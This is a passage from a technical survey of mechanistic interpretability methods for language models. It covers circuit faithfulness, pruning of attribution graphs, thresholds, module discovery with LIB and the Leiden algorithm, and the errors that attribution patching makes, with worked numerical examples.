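$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

From right to left, this is the change in the source, the target's response to it, and the metric's response to the target. Edges in an attribution graph leave out the metric's response. Edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction, which Marks and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 3, and 2 of this comes through an MLP feature that has its own edges to and from the stream. They subtract the 2, so the direct edge has a slope of 1. They then keep the edges whose average score has an absolute value above a second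 threshold, $T_E$.

How effects are combined across examples depends on whether the positions in those examples correspond. In sentences built from a template, the subject is always at the same position, so a feature at two positions is treated as two nodes, and each node's effect is averaged over the examples. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one example to the next, so a feature's effects are summed across all positions before averaging, and each feature appears in the circuit only once.

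### How much of subject-verb agreement the circuits recover

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits for four kinds of sentence, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words back. They used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and the much larger Gemma 2 2B. To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its mean value at that token position and measured the metric on new sentences. Faithfulness is

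$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node at its mean. If the metric is 3 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the new sentences contained different ones.

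| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes for most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons for half of the performance | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit that the researchers interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison with neurons overstates the advantage of features. The feature circuits include error nodes, each a whole vector that can carry anything the SAE missed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell severely and even large circuits could not restore it, though removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. The comparison also counts coordinates of the blocks' outputs and of the residual stream as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons inside the MLP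 blocks give much smaller circuits.

Features had a clearer advantage over neurons in interpretability. Machine learning researchers gave the features in the Pythia agreement circuit an average rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the neurons in the corresponding neuron circuit. Marks and colleagues also reversed the faithfulness test by removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

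The circuits that people read are less faithful than the headline figures suggest. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left few enough nodes to label by hand. In both models, some of the remaining features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number there. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. Together, the nodes recover only about a fifth of the preference for the right verb form, although they give a plausible account of how the models choose it. The finding that 100 nodes recover most of Pythia's performance is an average over all four kinds of sentence, which may be why 86 nodes do so much worse on this one.

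A practical test gives better evidence that the method selects nodes that matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. There were no contrasting pairs, so they scored each feature by the effect of setting it to zero. The resulting circuit had 67 features. They removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, many of which were features for gendered names and pronouns. On biographies of men and women in both professions, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. But the experiment ablated only nodes, so it doesn't test whether the edges between them were right.

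### Scaling up to in-context learning

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) applied the method to a harder behaviour, in-context learning, in Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow".

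Kharlapenko and colleagues had to change the original procedure to make it work. Summing a feature's effects over all positions would have merged its different roles, so they sorted the positions into types, such as input words, arrows and output words, and gave each feature one node per type. They also changed the metric. Scoring only the final answer favoured features that copy material from earlier in the prompt, so they scored the answers in all the examples except the first.

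Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. This isn't directly comparable with the results for agreement, because Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only the last eight of the model's 18 layers and set the removed features to zero. Zero ablation removes even features that are equally active on every prompt, so the circuit has to include any of these that the behaviour depends on. Mean ablation would leave them at their usual values. The score also depends on how much of the model the test removes. When they ablated features only in layers 11 and 12, circuits of 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach the same faithfulness.

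Using the circuits, the researchers found previously unknown features that are active on the output words and detect which task the examples illustrate. These features connect to features at the arrows that make the model carry out the task. When the researchers ablated the detecting features with attention patterns fixed, the features at the arrows became much weaker for most tasks, as the circuit implied. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, including naming a person's profession.

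### Pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph for one prompt can have millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output, including its influence through other nodes:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The entry $A_{ts}$ of the resulting matrix is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.
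3. Multiply the shares along each path between two nodes and add up the results for all paths.
4. Average the totals over the possible output tokens, weighting each token by its probability.

The matrix $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on. Step 3 therefore amounts to computing

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The graph has no loops, so the series has only as many nonzero terms as the longest path has steps. A node's influence on an output token is its entry in that token's row of $B$.

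An invented graph with four nodes shows the calculation. It has one token embedding, one error node, one feature and one output logit.

| Edge | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding → feature | 4 | 2/3 |
| Error → feature | 2 | 1/3 |
| Feature → logit | 3 | 0.75 |
| Embedding → logit | −1 | 0.25 |

The feature's influence on the logit is 0.75, from its direct edge. The embedding's influence is also 0.75, with 0.25 from its direct edge and $2/3 \times 0.75 = 0.5$ from the path through the feature. The error node reaches the logit only through the feature, so its influence is $1/3 \times 0.75 = 0.25$. The replacement score includes only the embedding's influence, so it is 0.75.

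The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from features or embeddings, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. This share is 1 for the logit and 2/3 for the feature. With weights of 1 for the logit and 0.75 for the feature, the completeness score is $(1 + 0.75 \times 2/3)/1.75 = 0.86$. Tracing the logit back to the feature raises this score even though part of the feature's own input is unexplained, whereas the replacement score counts only influence traced all the way back to the prompt.

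One score can change much more than the other. On the prompt where switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, the completeness score rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. The per-layer graph explained each step almost as well as the cross-layer graph. Its replacement score was probably lower because its paths were longer, so errors could enter at more points.

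Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it measures how much of the computation passes through a node, whether the node raises or lowers the output. This helps keep inhibitory features in the graph, but it means that influence can't be read as a share of the logit. In the example, the embedding adds 2 to the logit through the feature and subtracts 1 directly, for a net contribution of 1. The error node also contributes 1, so each accounts for half of the logit's value of 2, but the embedding has three times as much influence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would reduce the embedding's influence in the example to 2/3.

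They tested influence by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports counting indirect paths.

Pruning then takes two passes. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. In the example, the edges score 0.75 (feature to logit), 0.5 (embedding to feature), 0.25 and 0.25. An edge cut-off of 70% would leave only the path from the embedding through the feature to the logit.

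These percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the output the pruned graph explains, because influence that passes along a path counts at every node on it. The influences of the embedding, the feature and the error node sum to 1.75. To measure what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues recompute the completeness score with the removed nodes counted as errors. They report the results for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym:

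| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default thresholds, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For long prompts, building the full graph before pruning it is wasteful. Ameisen and colleagues can instead start at the output, trace the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, update the influences, and repeat until the graph reaches a chosen size. They treat a node as an error until they have traced its inputs.

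### What the thresholds decide

The acronym graph has no obvious stopping point for pruning, because the loss in completeness per node removed rises steadily. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. The loss is about 0.0016 per node from 137 to 55, and about 0.0043 per node from 55 to 27. The choice therefore depends on how many nodes a person is willing to read. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand.

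Other researchers use different thresholds. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also keep nodes that account for 80% of the effect on the output, but they set the edge threshold at 95%, and they prune some of the graphs they display at 50%. In the circuits that Marks and colleagues drew for Pythia-70M, the node threshold ranges from 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause to 0.4 for continuing a number sequence, and the edge threshold from 0.001 to 0.04. Two published circuits may therefore differ in size more because of the thresholds than because of the models.

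The type of threshold matters too. Suppose one behaviour depends on five nodes with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and another depends on ten nodes that each score 0.1. A fixed cut-off of 0.2 keeps two nodes for the first behaviour and none for the second, whose scores could be low only because an SAE has split one concept into ten features. Keeping the top three nodes gives circuits of equal size, but the choice among the second behaviour's ten tied nodes is arbitrary. Keeping enough nodes to reach 80% of the total score selects two for the first behaviour and eight for the second, which at least shows that the second computation is more spread out.

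Reporting results over a range of thresholds is more informative than reporting them for one circuit. Syed and colleagues do this for every value of $k$, and Marks and colleagues plot faithfulness against the number of nodes. These results show whether a small core accounts for the performance or whether performance keeps rising as the circuit grows. The circuit diagram and its explanation still describe the circuit at one threshold, so they should be reported with that circuit's faithfulness, as they are in the study of agreement.

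### Edges that matter only together

All three procedures score each node or edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Even when every score is correct, the edges with the highest individual scores may not form the best set.

Suppose the metric is $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1) + 0.6\,s_3$, all three sources are 1, and removing an edge sets its source to 0. Integrated gradients give the first two edges 0.5 each and the third 0.6. If the circuit is limited to two edges, ranking by score selects the third and one of the first two. This circuit recovers only 0.6 of the metric's value of 1.6, because the ReLU term acts as an AND and is zero unless both of its edges are kept. Choosing the first two edges would have recovered 1. The scores correctly divide up the total, so the mistake comes from using their ranking to select the circuit.

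Redundant edges cause the opposite problem. If the metric is $\min(1, s_1 + s_2) + 0.3\,s_3$, ranking edges by gradient or by single ablations puts the first two at the bottom, as with the earlier OR target. The selection may then discard both, which loses most of the metric.

A search that removes edges one at a time and measures again after each removal can handle redundancy. It can remove the first of two redundant edges without changing the behaviour, but the second then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. This is another reason to follow a gradient ranking with a slower search, as Syed and colleagues recommend, provided the ranking has not already discarded both edges. But which edge survives depends on the order of removal, and the final circuit contains only one of the two routes, with no indication that the other exists. Someone who then ablates the surviving edge in the full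 model will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the edge was spurious.

Testing every pair of edges would reveal pairwise interactions, but a thousand candidate edges make 499,500 pairs, and some computations need three or more edges at once. A practical compromise is to test groups based on the graph's structure, such as all the edges into one node. If removing a group changes the metric by much more or less than the sum of its edges' separate effects, those edges should be kept or dropped together.

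## Searching a whole network for modules

Each search so far has started from something a researcher chose, such as a verb, an acronym or a prompt. Researchers can also start with no behaviour in mind. They build one graph of all the features in a network, look for groups of features that interact mostly with each other, called modules, and only then ask what each module does. This could turn up mechanisms that nobody had thought to test for.

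There is some theoretical reason to expect networks to contain modules. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, a property called degeneracy, and a theory of learning predicts that training favours more degenerate solutions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) adds a heuristic argument that modular networks are more degenerate than others, so training should favour them too. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) of Bushnaq and colleagues is a practical attempt to find such modules.

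### Choosing the directions

LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so finding the features means choosing new axes for each layer. It chooses them in two steps, working backwards from the last layer.

The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. LIB drops the directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to a variance of 1.

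The second step looks at how these directions affect the next layer. For an input $x$, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes, in which $J_{ij}$ is the change in feature $i$ of the next layer per unit change in direction $j$ of this one. LIB combines the slopes from the whole dataset $D$ into one matrix:

$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x).$$

LIB uses the eigenvectors of $M$ as the new axes. These are also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked together. An axis with an eigenvalue of zero has no effect on the next layer, so LIB drops it. LIB multiplies each remaining axis by the square root of its eigenvalue, which makes influential features larger.

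Suppose a layer has three directions $u$, $v$ and $w$, each with a variance of 1, and the next layer has two features, $t_1 = 3u + 3v$ and $t_2 = u - v$. Both $u$ and $v$ affect both features, which makes four edges. The eigenvectors of $M$ are $p = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues of 18 and 2. In these axes, $t_1 = 4.24p$ and $t_2 = 1.41q$, so only two edges remain. $w$ has an eigenvalue of 0 and is dropped, whereas PCA alone would keep it.

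In a real network the slopes change from input to input, and no single set of axes simplifies all the Jacobians at once. Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and they have not proved that it always gives the fewest interactions.

Transformers need two adjustments to the graph. Each layer includes a copy of the residual stream, so that the layer contains everything the next one depends on. The variance that normalisation uses becomes a separate node, because otherwise every feature would seem to interact with every other feature through it.

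### Measuring and removing edges

The edges are RMS averages of integrated gradients between features in adjacent layers. In a transformer, this involves gradients between every pair of token positions, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce it by giving the attribution at each target position a random sign, adding them up, and squaring the total. If the attributions at two positions are 3 and 4, the total is ±7 or ±1. The squared total is 49 or 1, which averages to 25, the same as 3² + 4². One set of random signs per input is usually enough, since extra computation is better used on more inputs.

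To find out how many edges the network needs, they remove edges in order, starting with the smallest. Removing an edge sets its source to zero. As in path patching, the change applies only to the copy of the source that the target receives. A binary search then finds how many edges can be removed before accuracy or loss crosses a chosen limit.

The number of edges left is only an upper bound on the number needed. If an essential edge has a low score, the search stops at that edge and keeps every edge with a higher score, useful or not. A high count can therefore mean either that the features interact densely or that the scores rank the edges badly.

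### From edges to modules

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted modules with low node-connectivity, which is the smallest number of nodes one would have to delete to cut a module off from the rest of the graph. This is expensive to compute, so they used the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for dividing large graphs into communities. It looks for the division with the highest modularity score:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathcal{E}_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

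Here $\mathcal{E}_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at node $i$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The factor $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the weight inside modules and subtracts the amount we would expect if every node kept its total weight but connected at random. The resolution $\gamma$, normally 1, scales the subtracted amount, and lower values give fewer, larger modules.

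The weights are logarithms of the averaged attributions, $\mathcal{E}_{ij} = \log(E_{ij}/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest edge needed to keep the network accurate. Without the logarithm, a few very strong edges would determine the score. But a weak edge between two modules still connects them, and node-connectivity depends more on whether a connection exists than on its strength.

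For example, suppose the edges A → P and B → Q each have a strength of $1000\varepsilon$, and A → Q has a strength of $10\varepsilon$. With the raw strengths, A → Q makes up 0.5% of the total weight, and the division into {A, P} and {B, Q} scores 0.495, close to the 0.5 it would score without that edge. The base-10 logarithms of the strengths divided by $\varepsilon$ are 3, 3 and 1, so with these as weights A → Q makes up a seventh of the total and the score falls to 0.36. This is still higher than the score for a single module containing all four nodes, which is 0. If we lower $\gamma$ below about 0.29, the single module scores higher.

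### Modular addition

The first test was a task with a known solution. The network has to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Small transformers tend to learn this by computing something like $\cos(2\pi k(x+y-a)/113)$ for each possible answer $a$ at several frequencies $k$, then adding up the results. Every cosine peaks at the correct answer, and the cosines tend to cancel at the other answers. The calculations for different frequencies can stay mostly separate until the final sum, so a good search should put each frequency in its own module.

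Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such transformers from different random starts, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. They display the simplest of the five, for which they adjusted the resolution to 0.5. Its modules mostly separate the three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and they conclude that the algorithm does not reliably do what they wanted. Adjusting the resolution is much harder to justify in a language model, where nobody knows what the right modules look like.

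The basis itself did somewhat better than the module search. By a rough manual count across the five networks, 14 PCA features in the middle layers received input but seemed to affect nothing later, compared with three LIB features. Preserving 99.9% accuracy took fewer edges with LIB than with PCA in all five networks across the attention layer, but in only three across the MLP layer. LIB's features were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. Many more of them were dominated by a single frequency in one network, but the numbers were about the same in the other four.

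### An image classifier

The second test used CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the test images correctly, only a little better than a linear classifier on the pixels (41%). About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although 3,600 edges are possible between the two hidden layers. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA for every layer in all five networks.

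The researchers also noticed by eye a path of thick edges in the graph. The features along it distinguish animals from vehicles. Given a random animal and a random vehicle, the path's single direction in the final layer ranks them correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output. PCA spreads the same distinction over several directions.

Whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54% of the direction's variance. The rest could have been noise or served a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced the direction's value on each image with its average for the correct group, which removed the remaining variance. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests the rest was noise, since removing something useful should have done some harm.

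The gain is also about as large as expected. The network assigns about 88% of images to the correct group, so it names the exact class correctly for roughly 54% of those. Correcting the group on every image should therefore bring overall accuracy to about 54%. The result is good evidence about what the direction represents, but it doesn't support the module algorithm, because the researchers found the path by looking at the graph.

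### GPT-2 small

Neither the features nor the graph was interpretable in GPT-2 small. The token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB directions. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its weaker activations. PCA directions were about as hard to interpret.

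The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges while keeping the increase in loss below 0.1, a limit they call arbitrary and relatively large. Between two layers of 768 directions, that still leaves about 29,000 to 118,000 edges. LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in some layers. The researchers could interpret little of the graph apart from some connections involving position and normalisation, and they found no evidence of modules.

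### The basis, the averaging or the model

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the basis is at fault. They speculate that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case no choice of axes could separate them all. Their experiments can't confirm this, because every basis they tried assumes that there are no more features than dimensions. One alternative aligned each layer with the final layer instead of the next one, and gave similar results. For one modular addition network, it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB. Changing the axes evidently makes little difference while that assumption is kept.

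Averaging could also be responsible. If each text used only 1% of the edges, but different texts used different ones, the network would need a large share of the edges over the whole dataset even though its computation on any one text was sparse. The removal test on GPT-2 small can't detect this because it ranked edges by their average strength. Repeating the test on single texts, with edges ranked by their attributions on that text, would help to check. Averaging would be hiding the structure if a few edges were enough for each text. If each text still needed most of them, the problem would be the basis, the ranking or the model.

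The amount of data is another possible cause. The researchers computed Jacobians on only 500 sequences for GPT-2 small. They used 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, and LIB gave consistently sparser interactions than PCA in its attention and MLP layers. Either the extra data or the smaller model could explain the difference. They did not try more data on GPT-2 small, because the graph would not have been useful even if they could remove 90% of its edges instead of 80%.

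The module search's failure on GPT-2 small is only weak evidence that the model has no modules, because the search was unreliable even on modular addition, where there was good reason to expect separate frequencies. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also found readable connections in the same model using SAEs and transcoders, which allow more features than dimensions.

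Their search starts from a target, which is one of the model's outputs for what they call a global circuit and a single feature inside the model for a local one. They compute attributions backwards from the target and stop the gradient at any node whose score is below a threshold, so earlier nodes get no credit for routes that pass through discarded ones. On 20 prompts in which the model has to name the right person, this method recovered more of the output at a given circuit size than pruning after the backward pass.

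One local circuit explains a feature that is active inside square brackets. At three positions in a test sequence, a feature for the opening bracket contributed 104%, 103% and 314% of the inside-bracket feature's activation. The contributions exceed 100% because other features, such as one for the closing bracket, subtract from the total. Most of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head. Some of GPT-2 small's computation is therefore sparse and readable through these features, though the researchers chose a simple case.

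### Restricting the graph to one domain

Having more features than dimensions is not enough to make a whole-network graph readable. When Ameisen and colleagues used such features, interference obscured the virtual weights between them, so the researchers kept only the features active in two-digit addition. In their 18-layer model, this leaves 2,931 features and at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with nearly 50 trillion pairs for the full set.

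The resulting graph shows how the features interact across all the sums. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, exactly or approximately. They feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations of the two numbers, like the feature for 6 and 9 in the graph for 36 + 59. These feed "sum" features, which represent properties of the answer, such as its last digit or approximate size. Many features also promote suitable outputs directly. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, so the model seems to combine several pieces of partial information instead of following one procedure.

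This works partly because it reduces the number of pairs, and partly because the researchers can fully describe each feature within the domain. Both inputs run from 0 to 99, so they can plot a feature's activation for every possible sum on a 100-by-100 grid. They can then check whether an edge makes sense by comparing the plots of the two features it connects. However, the graph includes only direct connections through the residual stream, and it doesn't show what the same features do outside addition.

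This success is hard to compare with LIB's failure on GPT-2 small because the two studies differ in their features, models, domains and edge scores. The comparison within Ameisen and colleagues' work is more informative because they used the same kind of features and weights with and without the restriction.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) combines a restricted set of features with two kinds of graph. A static graph uses summary activation statistics to list the possible pathways between SAE features in two layers, with a transcoder supplying the links. A dynamic graph shows which of those pathways are active on a chosen piece of text. Using two graphs keeps the possible pathways separate from those active on one input, whereas an averaged graph merges them.

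### Later maps of whole networks

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids the choice of data by using only the weights. The nodes are attention heads, MLP neurons and the matrices that handle the model's input and output. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix through which a later one reads from it, the strength of their connection is

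$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With $d$ dimensions in the stream, the average of $C^2$ for randomly oriented components is exactly $1/d$, so each pair has a known chance level. Scoring all 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Wang also groups the heads into communities. One community contains all five known induction heads, which let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating this community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context. Removing induction heads should damage copying, so the more notable result is that all five were grouped together using only the weights. As with virtual weights, a strong connection in the map may carry nothing on real text, because the map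 shows only which connections the weights allow.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts. They used gradient times activation to find the five MLP neurons in each layer that most affected the model's top prediction. They then connected neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

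Counting this way can detect rare mechanisms that an average would hide. If two neurons each appear on one in 10,000 of the ten million prompts, they should coincide on about 0.1 prompts by chance, so 50 coincidences would be overwhelming evidence of a link. If each appears on 10% of the prompts, they should coincide about 100,000 times by chance, and 500 more coincidences would be only weak evidence.

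Shilov and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, kept groups of up to 128 neurons, and tested them on new prompts. To pass, a group had to meet three conditions within some set of the layers it spans:

- Ablating the group changes the prediction substantially.
- Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers also does so, apart from a few that are important on a large share of prompts.
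- Keeping the group and those few neurons while ablating the rest largely preserves the prediction.

One group contains six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating these neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Other groups close brackets, copy names from the context or do arithmetic, but groups that complete common phrases are the largest category.

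For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when a group had to account for at least 12 layers. No single resolution reached more than 5.7%, so combining several divisions of the same graph accounts for much of the coverage. The results also depended on the data used to build the graph. Within each division, a neuron can belong to only one group, even if several mechanisms use it. The method covers only the last token position, so it misses computations spread across the prompt.

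These results show that small, reusable groups exist for at least some behaviours in a large language model. But an edge in this graph means only that two neurons tend to matter for the same predictions, not that one affects the other. Neurons that push the output in the same direction can therefore form a strong community without any functional connection between them. The neurons in the "an" group are partly redundant in this way. In a test on 100 prompts, removing any one of them had almost no effect, while removing three could change the prediction substantially.

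## When a gradient score misjudges the effect of an intervention

Most of these searches use gradients to pick candidates and run real interventions only on those. If a component's gradient score is far too low, nobody patches it and the mistake goes unnoticed. To measure such errors, researchers patch every component on the same input and compare the results with the gradient estimates.

Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything else about the input fixed. If patching changes the activation by $\delta$, the true effect and the attribution-patching estimate are

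$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

The gradient score equals the intervention's effect if $M$ is linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Error arises when the gradient passes through the original model's nonlinear steps, as in edge attribution patching and sparse feature circuits. Edges in an attribution graph don't have this error within the replacement model, because every connection there is linear. The earlier OR example is a different problem, because the gradient and the effect of ablation were both zero.

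### How the estimate goes wrong

The simplest error occurs when the target's activation function is flat at its current input. Suppose a target feature has a preactivation of −0.5, so its ReLU outputs 0, and patching a source adds 2 to the preactivation. The target's output rises to 1.5, but the ReLU's slope at −0.5 is zero, so the gradient score is also zero.

Attention has flat regions too. A head scores each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, if the first position's score is higher by $x$, its weight is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. When $x$ is 8, the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.0003, so the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. If patching lowers $x$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.0034, about 260 times too small.

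The gradient can also overestimate the effect. If $x$ starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and patching raises it to 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will rise by 2.5, but it can rise by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

Small errors can also become large when effects along different paths cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient score is right about the direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, which is 90% too low. This cancellation happens within one input, so taking absolute values before averaging over a dataset doesn't prevent it.

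The last cause is curvature in later layers. Suppose a component adds $a$ to the residual stream, a later layer squares it, and the metric is $a^2$. Patching $a$ from 1 to 3 raises the metric from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so the gradient estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The component itself is linear, so the error comes entirely from the squaring in the later layer.

### AtP\* and the components that attribution patching misses

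Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of these errors, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They assume that researchers will check the top-ranked components by patching them, so the serious errors are false negatives, which are important components ranked too low to be checked. They found two classes of false negatives, one caused by saturated attention and the other by paths whose effects cancel. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

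The first fix applies to a head's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key instead of using the slope of the softmax, then multiplies the change in the weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. In the example above, it would use the true change of −0.88 in place of −0.0034. Any nonlinearity after the softmax can still cause an error. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

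The second fix, GradDrop, disrupts cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model has four layers, the component is in layer 1, and its indirect path goes through layer 3. The four estimates are 0, 0.05, 5 and 0.05, which give a score of 1.7. This is higher than the true effect of 0.5, but it moves the component up the list, so someone will check it. The boost shrinks as models get deeper. With 36 layers and the same single indirect path, the score would be about 0.19.

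On a prompt where Pythia-12B names the country that Barcelona is in, many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys whose attention weights changed a lot under patching. The first fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. GradDrop mattered for a few neurons. Of the three it helped most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so indirect effects must have nearly cancelled the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation would have to be between indirect paths.

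These misses were a small minority of the important components. Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching components in blocks. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because the paths that cancel tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

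The AtP\* paper also describes a check for components that the method still misses. The check sets aside the top-ranked components and patches random subsets of the rest. If subsets that include a given neuron change the metric by 0.50 on average and subsets without it by 0.47, the neuron's own effect is about 0.03. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the remaining components, at a chosen confidence level. The estimate is unbiased only if the components' effects are additive, though the bias from simple interactions is small when each subset contains few components. The check is especially useful for a dataset because each random subset can use a different prompt, which takes much less computation than patching 1,024 top-ranked components on every prompt.

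### Adding a second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate itself. They expand the effect of a patch as

$$\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which doesn't require the whole Hessian. A second backward pass, through the calculation of $\nabla M\cdot\delta$, gives the product $H\delta$ directly. In the example with $a^2$, the second derivative is 2, so the added term is $\frac{1}{2}\times 2\times 2^2 = 4$ and the corrected estimate is exactly 8.

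The same term gives a warning when an estimate is unreliable. Their reliability score is

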